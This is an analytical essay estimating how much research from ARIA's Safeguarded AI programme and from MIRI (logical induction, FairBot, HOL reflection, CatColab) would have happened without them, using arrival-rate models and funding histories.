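A reservoir that supplies water to a hydroelectric plant can be modelled as one system connected to another. Each system has an interface through which it interacts with other systems. The reservoir's might be its outflow, and the plant's might be its water intake and power output. A composition pattern specifies how the two systems connect. Given the pattern and a model of each system, the theory produces a model of the combined system.

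In mathematical terms, let S(I) be the set of all systems with interface I. A pattern w that joins n systems with interfaces I₁ to Iₙ into a larger system with interface J gives the operation:

S(w): S(I₁) × … × S(Iₙ) → S(J)

An operad is a collection of patterns like w that can be plugged into one another. For example, the combined reservoir and plant can become one part of a regional grid.

The word "double" refers to a second kind of relationship, a map from one system to another. A map can show that a simple model of the reservoir behaves like a more detailed one, or identify a state in which the water level stays constant. Some earlier theories could describe patterns of connection but not maps between systems with different interfaces. Others included those maps but required each interface to have separate inputs and outputs. Libkind and Myers wanted a theory with both flexible patterns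 of connection and these maps.

This makes it possible to combine maps along with the systems they describe. If simple models of the reservoir and plant both match the detailed versions, and the connections between them are compatible, the combined simple model matches the combined detailed one. A Lyapunov function can also be treated as a map, so engineers might one day prove a grid is stable by combining proofs about its parts. Libkind and Myers left this for future work, and by April 2026 Myers and Matteo Capucci had written a paper on combining Lyapunov functions.

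Much of the theory grew out of work that had nothing to do with AI. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, explains that his team uses mathematical objects called structured and decorated cospans to join models of disease. For instance, a model of vaccination and a model of hospital admissions might share a count of infected people. Baez says this mathematics helped inspire the double operadic theory. He has an interest in getting credit, but Libkind and Myers also cite his work as a precursor to theirs.

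Capucci made a similar point about the wider toolkit in a reply to Baez, writing that much of it involves "putting together already existing things" and that the novelty is "mostly in doing all of it at once". This is fairly good evidence because it comes from an ARIA grantee.

Without ARIA, Libkind and Myers would probably have developed something similar. Myers had been working on a related approach since at least 2021, and both had ties to the Topos Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, by 2022. ARIA may have brought the theory forward by two to five years, which corresponds to an arrival rate of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 per year. That rate includes the chance that the same researchers would have done the work with another funder's money.

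### CatColab and the Topos Institute

The Topos Institute also makes CatColab, a website where people can build formal models together, editing the same model at the same time. Users choose the kind of diagram they need and fill in its parts as they would fill in cells in a notebook. An epidemiologist might make one box for infected people and another for recovered people, with an arrow for the flow between them.

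CatColab uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies relationships and how they combine, to handle different kinds of model in the same way. For example, biologists draw networks in which genes activate or suppress one another, and economists and ecologists draw diagrams of feedback in markets or ecosystems. These diagrams have the same mathematical structure, so the programmers can use the same code for both.

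According to Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024), the institute's earlier tools, called AlgebraicJulia, required users to learn both programming and a good deal of category theory. The institute built CatColab to reach people who knew neither. The announcement doesn't mention AI safety, and it credits recent research by Evan Patterson and Michael Lambert with making the software possible.

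The first version of CatColab appeared in October 2024, a few months after Safeguarded AI began, and the software had reached version 0.4 by January 2026. In May 2025, Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) advertised for the institute's first full-time software engineers and said that CatColab would eventually help users check whether a design meets its specification. That feature fits ARIA's goals well, but it would also be useful to engineers with no interest in AI. The institute said its funding came from research grants, industrial contracts and philanthropy, but did not say which would pay for the new engineers.

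The institute had several funders before ARIA. According to Topos Institute's *The Journey So Far, and The Path Ahead* (2022), it had raised more than $5 million since late 2019. About 65% came from competitive research grants, mostly from the US government, and the rest from private donors. The institute was already making tools for epidemiologists and had begun a project with Chevron and a US government standards agency on managing complex engineering work.

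Topos Institute's *Single Audit Reports* (2024) gives amounts for the year to September 2023, when the institute spent $871,304 of federal money:

| Source | Spending |
|---|---|
| Defense Department research and technology grants, through the University of Florida | $507,809 |
| Air Force basic research | $350,195 |
| National Science Foundation | $13,300 |

The University of Florida money probably came from DARPA. It has the same federal program number as a funding notice from DARPA (2025), and Topos Institute's *Team* lists DARPA as a funder.

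In an interview with FreakTakes, a newsletter about research organisations, Topos chief executive Brendan Fong estimated that at least half of the money from early DARPA contracts paid for work the institute would have pursued anyway with an unrestricted grant. This suggests that Topos has a research agenda of its own and that different funders can pay for much the same work. The work still might not have happened without DARPA, because the institute might not have found such a grant.

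Money was still a constraint. Fong told FreakTakes that he would welcome about $10 million to develop the foundations of the institute's modelling software. So even if CatColab would have existed without ARIA, ARIA's support could have made it grow faster.

ARIA also seems to have brought forward and enlarged the institute's British branch, which Topos had already planned. In 2022, Topos had office space in Oxford and wanted to turn it into an active research centre, but it still had to raise money for its expansion. By August 2025 it had a UK branch, which Baez described as "largely funded by ARIA". Most of the new group's value lies in what it produces, so adding the group's value to that of its papers and software would count most of it twice.

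Alignment donors had supported Topos before ARIA did. Tallinn was an early donor, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended up to $1.1 million for the institute between 2024 and 2026. By 2022, Topos had also held an AI safety workshop that opened with a conversation between Tallinn and David Dalrymple, who was directing Safeguarded AI by 2025. Without the alignment motive, Topos would therefore lose more of its support than it would without ARIA's program alone.

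### How much the program added

The estimates below are judgements about what would have happened without Safeguarded AI. They use the same 3% discount rate as before and, for software, an assumed 10% annual decline in usefulness.

| Product | Closest independent driver | Main effect of the program | λ | Share of gross value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday proof tools for AI agents | Lean FRO and its customers | Slightly larger scale | 1 or more | 12% or less |
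| Open proof database for many agents | AI companies and Lean FRO | Speed and direction | 0.2–0.5 | 21–39% |
| Common language for probabilistic and physical systems | Control engineers and academic verification groups | Direction, and possibly existence | 0.05–0.2 | 13–38% |
| Double operadic theory | The same researchers with other funding | Speed | 0.2–0.5 | 6–13% |
| CatColab | Topos's other funders | Speed and scale | 0.5–1 | 12–21% |

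A small share of a widely used tool could still be worth more than a large share of an obscure one. The estimates for the database and common language also assume that the teams finish both and that other people use them. Lean took about eight years from its first code to the result that convinced many mathematicians it was useful, whereas Safeguarded AI is due to end after about three and a half years.

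The figure for CatColab applies only to improvements made with ARIA's help. Topos had already done much of the underlying research with other funding. If ARIA paid for a feature that connects CatColab to a proof checker, an evaluator should estimate when that feature would have appeared without ARIA's money, and leave out the existing modelling tools.

Displacement of other work could reduce all these estimates. About 50 category theorists and software engineers attended a Safeguarded AI meeting in Bristol in August 2025, and Baez found it "remarkable" how many of Britain's applied category theorists were involved. The field is small, so ARIA can't expand it quickly without drawing people away from other projects. Baez decided not to join and continued developing mathematics for epidemiology. He also mentioned a colleague who had worked on ways to measure biodiversity.

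If ARIA's recruits would otherwise have worked on the same theory at a university, the program would have displaced less research, but it would also have added less. Software engineers are easier to replace than specialists in double categories, so money spent on engineering probably displaces less research.

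## Results in logic and decision theory

Many of the category theorists whom ARIA recruited could have done similar work with other funding. MIRI, the nonprofit behind much of agent foundations, by contrast chose questions that fewer people wanted to fund. Between 2014 and 2016, MIRI researchers and their collaborators released three results that might be useful outside alignment research. One is a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Another shows how programs can cooperate after reading each other's code, and the third lets a proof assistant reason about its own logic.

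### Probabilities for unproved statements

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because a consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

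*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market sets a price for every sentence, while a separate process slowly adds to a list of proved theorems. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

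Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $4.50 before then, and its profit afterwards grows by 50 cents a day forever, so the market fails the criterion.

To state the criterion exactly, let Tᵢ(P) be what the trader buys and sells on day i at the prices P, including the cash it pays or receives. Let Dₙ be the list of theorems proved by day n. A world W labels every sentence true or false in a way that agrees with Dₙ and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and W(T) is what a set of holdings T would be worth if those labels were correct. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

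{ W(T₁(P) + … + Tₙ(P)) : n ≥ 1, W agrees with Dₙ }

has a lower limit but no upper limit.

Under this definition, traders can profit on sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose mathematicians prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither has its own proof. A trader who bought ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents has spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

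Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always produce prices that meet the criterion. This is difficult because prices depend on what traders do, and traders respond to prices. For example, a sentence might be true only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would leave the market with no stable price. The paper therefore requires traders to adjust their orders continuously as prices change. A trader that moves smoothly from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither. The algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

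Many other properties follow from the criterion. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If a short program can list a series of true theorems, their prices approach $1 long before anyone could prove them one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

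The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody can calculate how long its prices will take to become reliable. Users also can't direct it at one question they care about. Any spillover therefore has to come from the definition and the proofs, which other theorists might build on.

### Who else might have found logical induction

| Earlier work | What it achieved | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
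| Haim Gaifman, 1964 | Conditions for consistent probabilities over all sentences | A description of how a limited reasoner gets there |
| Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability, by 2005 | Forecasts that a continuous betting strategy can't beat | Bets on sentences with logical links, which may never settle |
| Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, 2012 | A learning method based on a prediction market | An extension from ordinary events to all of mathematics |
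| Marcus Hutter and colleagues, 2013 | Probabilities on sentences that learn general laws from examples | Any way for a computer to approximate them |

Gaifman worked on the problem of limited reasoners in 2004, but Garrabrant and colleagues borrowed his earlier concept, which describes what a reasoner should believe after an infinite amount of thought. Logical induction also sets requirements for the reasoner's beliefs while it is still thinking.

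Hutter's team had a different goal. They wanted a reasoner that sees more and more examples of a general law to eventually become certain of it, a condition Gaifman had proposed. Logical inductors can't satisfy this condition, because no computable method can do so and also be consistent in the limit. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that a computer can't even approximate the probabilities Hutter's team had defined. Anyone continuing the team's work would have had to give up its main goal before reaching logical induction.

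Shafer and Vovk's approach was much closer. They rebuilt probability theory as a game in which a player called Skeptic tries to get rich by betting against a Forecaster. *Defensive forecasting*, a 2005 paper in this tradition, has Skeptic announce a continuous function S(p), the size of the bet for each possible forecast p. Forecaster then chooses p, and the outcome y turns out to be 1 or 0. Skeptic's capital changes by

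S(p) · (y − p)

If S(p) is zero for some forecast p, Forecaster chooses that p and there is no bet. If S is positive everywhere, Forecaster chooses p = 1, so that y − p can't be positive. If S is negative everywhere, Forecaster chooses p = 0. Skeptic therefore gains nothing in any of the three cases.

This is essentially how a logical inductor finds its prices, and the method was in print 11 years before logical induction. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, also from 2005, extended it from yes-or-no outcomes to more general ones. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits a general version to Akimichi Takemura in 2004 and describes a still earlier counterpart by Leonid Levin, so the central method was itself discovered more than once.

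In these games, though, each bet is settled before the next one begins. A bet on a mathematical conjecture may stay open for centuries, and the trader's other bets may be logically connected to it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had to decide what counts as a profit in the meantime, and they used the worlds in their definition to do so. They also had to show that one criterion implies many other properties.

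Soares (2016) writes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI reached the result by trying to combine two of its weaker algorithms. One respected logical relationships between claims, and the other learned statistical patterns, such as the frequency of digits in π. The simple versions interfered with each other. Soares was MIRI's executive director and so not a neutral source, but his account fits the dates of the papers. It suggests that a rival would have had to want both properties at once to reach the same result.

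If the main ingredients were available by 2005, 11 years passed before anyone discovered the result. The chance of no rival discovery in that time is 11% at an arrival rate of 0.2 a year, 33% at 0.1 and 58% at 0.05. MIRI's theorem couldn't have deterred rivals during those years, because it didn't exist yet. A rate of 0.02 to 0.1 seems reasonable, which gives MIRI credit for 23% to 60% of the result's gross value at the usual 3% discount rate. The most likely rival would have been a specialist in game-theoretic probability who became curious about arithmetic.

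### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would get more if they both cooperated.

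The outcome of a prisoner's dilemma can change if each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting something else. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of arrangement a program equilibrium.

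Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues solved this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with a program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Provided the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can trick FairBot into cooperating and then defect.

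Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, which follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. This is less obvious because each FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem states that if the axioms can prove □P → P, where □P means "the axioms can prove P", then they can prove P.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument has five steps:

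1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. From the code, the axioms can therefore prove □B → A and □A → B.
2. Putting these together, if A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as P. The axioms can therefore prove "A and B".

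Each FairBot's search finds this proof, so both cooperate. The two programs can differ in their code, their programming language and even their axioms, as long as both sets of axioms are strong enough for the argument.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, which first checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

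### A likely multiple discovery

Program equilibrium arose without alignment as a motive. In 1984, the economist R. Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. J. V. Howard described it again in 1988, and Tennenholtz did so in 2004. If Howard and Tennenholtz each worked it out independently, it was rediscovered twice in 20 years, or about 0.1 times a year.

Tennenholtz's paper also led to work by economists and computer scientists, who had their own reasons to be interested. Economists, for example, would want to know what contracts can achieve even if no one built advanced AI. In 2012 Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied players who write contracts that refer to one another, including when the players have private information. Like the logicians, they used a numerical code that lets one formal text refer to another.

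The closest rival is a 2013 paper by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, who also wanted programs to respond to what an opponent does instead of the exact text of its code. Their method looks for combinations of choices that are consistent with both programs. Barasz and colleagues object that there are sometimes several such combinations and sometimes none, so the method doesn't always determine what a program should do. For two FairBots, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are consistent, and choosing between them requires Löb's theorem.

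Two groups therefore worked on the same weakness at about the same time and reached different solutions. As with the economists studying the minimum wage, neither group's work should be treated as a full replacement for the other's. An evaluator who cares about robust cooperation by any method might put λ at 0.1 to 0.5 and credit the 2014 paper with 6% to 23% of the gross value. For the proof based on Löb's theorem, 0.05 to 0.1 seems fairer, because ten years passed after Tennenholtz's paper and logicians had known the theorem for much longer. That would raise the share to between 23% and 38%.

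MIRI can't take credit for all of this work. Barasz and colleagues say that Vladimir Slepnev, who isn't one of their paper's six authors, first proved the FairBot result in an unpublished draft. Without their paper, the basic theorem would probably still have circulated among people interested in decision theory. The paper added a general theory of programs that act on proofs about each other, software that works out what any two such programs will do, and PrudentBot.

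*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a simpler solution, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. The note shows that this program also cooperates with proof-based FairBots. Because this solution came after FairBot and addressed the same problem, it provides little evidence about λ, but it reduces the later value of the Löb method for anyone who only needs a program that works.

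### A proof assistant that reasons about itself

Software that updates itself might be designed to install a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. That version would have to check the next one, and so on. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a program that reasons with such a system can't prove that everything the system proves is true.

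In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar partly solved this problem in HOL, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. They built a model of HOL inside HOL and assumed that there are n inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove they exist. If the inner system can prove a statement by assuming n of these sets, the outer system can conclude that the statement is true by assuming n + 1. Each version of the software can therefore accept proofs from a successor that assumes one fewer. The chain of successors is finite, but the user can make it as long as they like by choosing n at the start.

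The 2015 paper built on several academic projects. John Harrison had modelled HOL Light, a related system, inside itself in 2006, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals in a similar way with the proof assistant Coq in 2010. CakeML, a verified implementation of a programming language, and Milawa, a self-verifying theorem prover, had also made progress on this kind of reflection. HOL and CakeML had their own academic funding, and Kumar, a major contributor to HOL, had worked on some of the research that the paper used, so MIRI was in effect using skills that other funders had paid to develop.

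In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert called the need for some kind of layering "folklore" among specialists. In the reviewer's opinion, the new contributions were recognizing the connection to self-updating software and building the first working system that could support a tower of any chosen height in a general-purpose logic.

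The same reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, and that one of them could finish the implementation in well under a year. Universities could train a few more people each year, but mostly steered students to more fashionable topics. If each of the 20 completed one project a year, chosen at random from 400, the arrival rate would be 0.05 a year. If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.1 and the tool's usefulness declines by 10% a year, the program added 57% to 87% of the tool's gross value.

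The reflection tool's gross value may be small. The paper included no example of self-updating software, and the reviewer doubted that the tool could yet check a proof from inside HOL, which such software would need to do. Kumar led a follow-on project funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Soares reported in 2016 that the project was going slowly because HOL needed more development. Any improvements to HOL from that project could have reached more users than the reflection tool did.

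Soares also said that MIRI didn't expect anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers. He wanted to "nudge the program verification community" towards tools for systems that change over time, and doubted that researchers there would build them by default. MIRI was therefore aiming for a direction effect, and the best evidence of success would be later work on adaptive systems by verification researchers with no connection to MIRI.

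### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, commissioned the reviews in 2016 to help it decide on a grant to MIRI. It asked for five recent results that MIRI considered especially good. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers of papers. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare impressions.

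| Result | Reviewers | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | One outside expert, two advisers | Impressive, and few people could have done it |
| Optimal predictors | Two outside experts, two advisers | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Two outside experts, two advisers | Competent, but of doubtful interest |
| Learning with unbounded delays | Two outside experts, two advisers | Easy to reproduce, with gaps in the proofs |
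| Logical induction | Dewey and Christiano only | No outside review, because MIRI had not yet released it |

MIRI later combined two algorithms, inductive coherence and learning with unbounded delays, into logical induction. The outside reviewers saw the papers on those two algorithms but not logical induction itself. Soares agreed with one reviewer that neither paper was especially compelling on its own.

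The reviews of the paper on delays show how hard it is for experts to judge novelty. The paper is about how well a program can learn to make predictions if the answers arrive later and later. One reviewer listed many researchers who had worked on delayed feedback and said that earlier results already covered some unbounded delays. The other knew of no previous paper on unbounded delays. The first thought an expert could reproduce the main ideas in a couple of weeks and would need another month or two for a correct proof, while the second thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two.

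Those times don't measure how soon the results would have appeared anyway, because a result that takes an afternoon to prove can still go unproved for decades if nobody wants it. The first reviewer called one of the paper's observations trivial and added that nobody had published it before.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. Its advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, although that money also funded much else. The advisers also thought the agenda was unlikely to reduce risks from AI, especially if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

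The sample may have been unfair to MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff to learn what an additional employee would contribute. It also avoided older papers because Christiano had co-written some of them, including the one on FairBot. MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. That prediction came true, but it would also have come true if the research was poor.

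Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. Its reasons for making the grant included uncertainty about its own verdict and its belief that MIRI had done important early work explaining the alignment problem. It also noted that MIRI was less likely than other possible grantees to attract traditional funders, which is a reason to expect that much of MIRI's work would not have been funded otherwise.

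A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years.

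One expert's enthusiasm is modest evidence of spillovers, particularly when that expert already cared about AI safety. The reviewers also mostly considered whether MIRI's research would make AI safer. To judge whether logicians or economists found the research useful, one has to look at what they did with it.

### Later use of the results

Barasz and colleagues reasoned about FairBots that can search every proof, which no real computer can do. They remarked that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch, who helped write *Logical Induction*, nonetheless had to prove a new version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots cooperate when their searches stop at length k". Suppose the axioms prove, for every large enough k, that p(k) would be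 true if it had a proof no longer than f(k). If f grows fast enough, the axioms prove p(k) itself for every large enough k. FairBots with limited but sufficient search time therefore still cooperate.

The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, a leading logic journal, published Critch's theorem in 2019. The journal does not focus on alignment, so its editors presumably thought the result would interest logicians. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell applied similar ideas to designing institutions whose members can inspect each other's rules.

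More recently, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) used FairBot in research on AI agents that choose their behaviour in response to each other's policies. An appendix repeats the argument from Löb's theorem to show that such agents can reach a cooperative equilibrium. This is a real but limited use outside agent foundations. Tennenholtz's program would also have shown that cooperative equilibria exist, and the FairBot proof added one that doesn't depend on identical code.

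Logical induction has inspired more theory. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) published a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a theory of bounded inductive rationality. Their ideal agent keeps testing every efficient strategy that promises high rewards, and follows the ones that deliver them. This fills one of the gaps in the 2016 paper, which explains how to set probabilities but not how to use them to make decisions.

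*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls Garrabrant's method "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" and develops an alternative way to bet on statements that may never be proved or disproved. Such work counts as a spillover if its authors would have had a worse starting point without Garrabrant's method, even if they end up replacing it.

Some of this follow-up came from people already connected to MIRI. Critch was at MIRI when he worked on logical induction, and Demski had written a paper with MIRI researchers in 2016. Their later papers count towards MIRI's influence, but they are weaker evidence that people outside alignment wanted the results.

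### Neglect and usefulness

Soares argued that MIRI could make more of a difference by choosing questions that don't suit the established methods of computer science. He described its most interesting findings as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches" and thought a nonprofit could produce them because they were an awkward fit for universities. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review* (2017), a guide for donors, similarly judged individual papers by whether researchers unconcerned with safety would probably have written them anyway.

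However, people may neglect a question because the answer wouldn't be useful. One outside reviewer of the inductive coherence paper knew of nobody working on anything quite like it, which is evidence of high additionality, but also found the results uninteresting.

The formula for added value, B/(r + λ), shows how the two effects combine. Suppose rivals appear in proportion to how much people want a result, at a rate of 0.1 a year for every £1 million of yearly benefit:

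| Yearly benefit | Arrival rate λ | Share that is additional | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.1m | 0.01 | 75% | £2.5m |
| £1m | 0.1 | 23% | £7.7m |
| £10m | 1 | 3% | £9.7m |

The most neglected result has the highest share and the lowest added value. Under this assumption, a program would add more by working on popular questions, even though it would deserve little of the credit for the answers. If interest grew with the square of the benefit instead, the £10 million result would attract so many rivals that a program would add only £1 million by producing it, and the result in the middle row would be the best choice.

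Neglect is a much better sign when it is unrelated to usefulness. If a result worth £1 million a year falls between two departments, so that only 1% as many people would pursue it as its value would justify, it has a λ of 0.001 and adds £32 million. Soares's argument relies on cases like this. The HOL reviewer's remark about fashionable topics gives that argument some support, since the skills were rare for reasons largely unrelated to the work's value.

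But supporters can always imagine such a case. *What just happened?*, an essay about alignment researchers' role in speeding up AI, warns that people who want to have an impact can easily find a counterfactual that flatters them. It mainly criticizes researchers at AI companies, some of whom excused risky work by saying that others would do it anyway. Theorists are tempted to make the opposite claim, that nobody else would have done their work. Both claims are hard to disprove once the work is finished.

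A more reliable sign is that other people had asked for the result and failed to produce it. Logical induction does best on this test. Besides Good, the statistician Leonard Savage and the philosopher Ian Hacking had written about the problem in 1967, and philosophers and computer scientists were still discussing it in 2013. FairBot answered a question that game theorists had raised but could partly answer in other ways. Far fewer people wanted self-updating software that proves its successors safe, so the HOL tool probably has the highest additional share of the three and the least value to outsiders.

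## AI systems as another source of the same results

MIRI's reflection tool has a high additional share because perhaps 20 people had the skills to build it, and few of them wanted to. AI systems are making rare skills less of an obstacle, so a byproduct that no human group would have made for decades may soon be easy to get for anyone who thinks to ask an AI system for it.

### How AI changes the baseline

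Take the software worth £10 million a year again, with a 3% discount rate. If hardly anyone else is interested, λ is 0.02 and the program adds £200 million. Now suppose that AI systems raise the rate to 1 after three years. The integral for added value splits into the years before the jump and the years after it:

Added value = ∫₀³ 10 · e^(−0.05t) dt + e^(−0.15) · 10/1.03 = 27.9 + 8.4 ≈ £36 million

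The program loses 82% of its added value, although the software is as useful as before and no human rival has appeared. The result depends heavily on the date of the jump:

| AI raises λ from 0.02 to 1 after | Added value |
|---|---|
| 1 year | £19m |
| 3 years | £36m |
| 5 years | £52m |
| 10 years | £85m |
| Never | £200m |

Popular byproducts lose less value because their rivals were already close. If λ starts at 0.2, the same jump after three years reduces the added value from £43 million to £27 million. AI therefore most weakens the argument that a small chance of having no rivals can justify a program. An evaluator who gave that slow case a 10% chance and close rivals a 90% chance put the expected value at £29 million. With the jump three years away, the expected value falls to £12 million, and the slow case's share of it falls from 70% to 29%.

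The loss is even larger for a byproduct that doesn't exist yet. If the software takes four years to build, it is worth £164 million at the start of the project in the slow case, but only £3 million if the jump comes after three years. A team that used AI to finish in two years would raise the £3 million to £17 million.

AI also speeds up human rivals. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Researchers had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If every rival team sped up that much, a λ of 0.1 would become 0.18, and the software's added value would fall from £77 million to £48 million. One programming task can't justify assuming that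 every team would, but it does show that λ can rise without any AI system working alone.

Older results keep the credit for years that have already passed. If λ stays at 0.05, in the middle of the range suggested for logical induction, a theorem has an additional share of 38%. If the theorem came out in 2016 and in 2026 AI raised λ to 1, the share is 22%. If the same theorem came out today and AI raised λ to 1 three years from now, the share would be 10%.

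### ARIA's cancelled award

ARIA's decision to move £18 million to Safeguarded AI's toolkit is the clearest case of a funder acting on this reasoning. In April 2025, ARIA invited teams to compete for a single award to adapt leading AI models to build mathematical models of real systems, reason consistently from them, verify that a plan was safe, and train controllers that could pass the verification. ARIA offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The main project would run through 2026 and 2027.

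ARIA's funding call already required applicants to address the counterfactual. They had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools performed, then forecast how much performance would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA also reserved the right not to fund any of the applicants.

Shortly before full proposals were due on 1 October 2025, David Dalrymple, then the program's director, told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every team. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop the selection. Dalrymple hadn't realised that was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

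Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same trend. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the capabilities were likely "to come online soon by default".

This is better evidence than most claims about additionality. ARIA made the judgement before anyone knew the outcome, and gave up an award worth almost a third of the program's budget, whereas funders usually have an interest in saying that a project needs them. But the judgement was still a forecast, and the proposals may also have been weak, in which case ARIA gave up less than it seems. According to Ammann, the program was also shifting its focus to making society more resilient, because early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

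The forecast mattered because the project would have taken two years. If λ was 1, there was only a 14% chance that nobody else would have the capabilities by the end of 2027. If λ was 0.2, that chance was 67%, and the award would have been much easier to defend.

### Formal proof after ARIA's decision

Evidence for the forecast arrived within months. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) reports that in early 2026 an AI model with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, from C into Lean. The Lean version passed zlib's tests, and the model then proved it correct. According to clawdbytes' *When AI writes the software, who verifies it* (2026), the model was Anthropic's Claude, and Kim Morrison of Lean FRO ran the experiment with minimal human guidance.

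The main theorem covers every file smaller than about a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

By June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) showed a more general version, in which the user chooses the size limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an outside programmer's attempt to break the software. A Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times on deliberately awkward inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a serious flaw in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that every Lean program relies on. It also found that a tiny malicious file could crash the archive-opening code, which nobody had verified.

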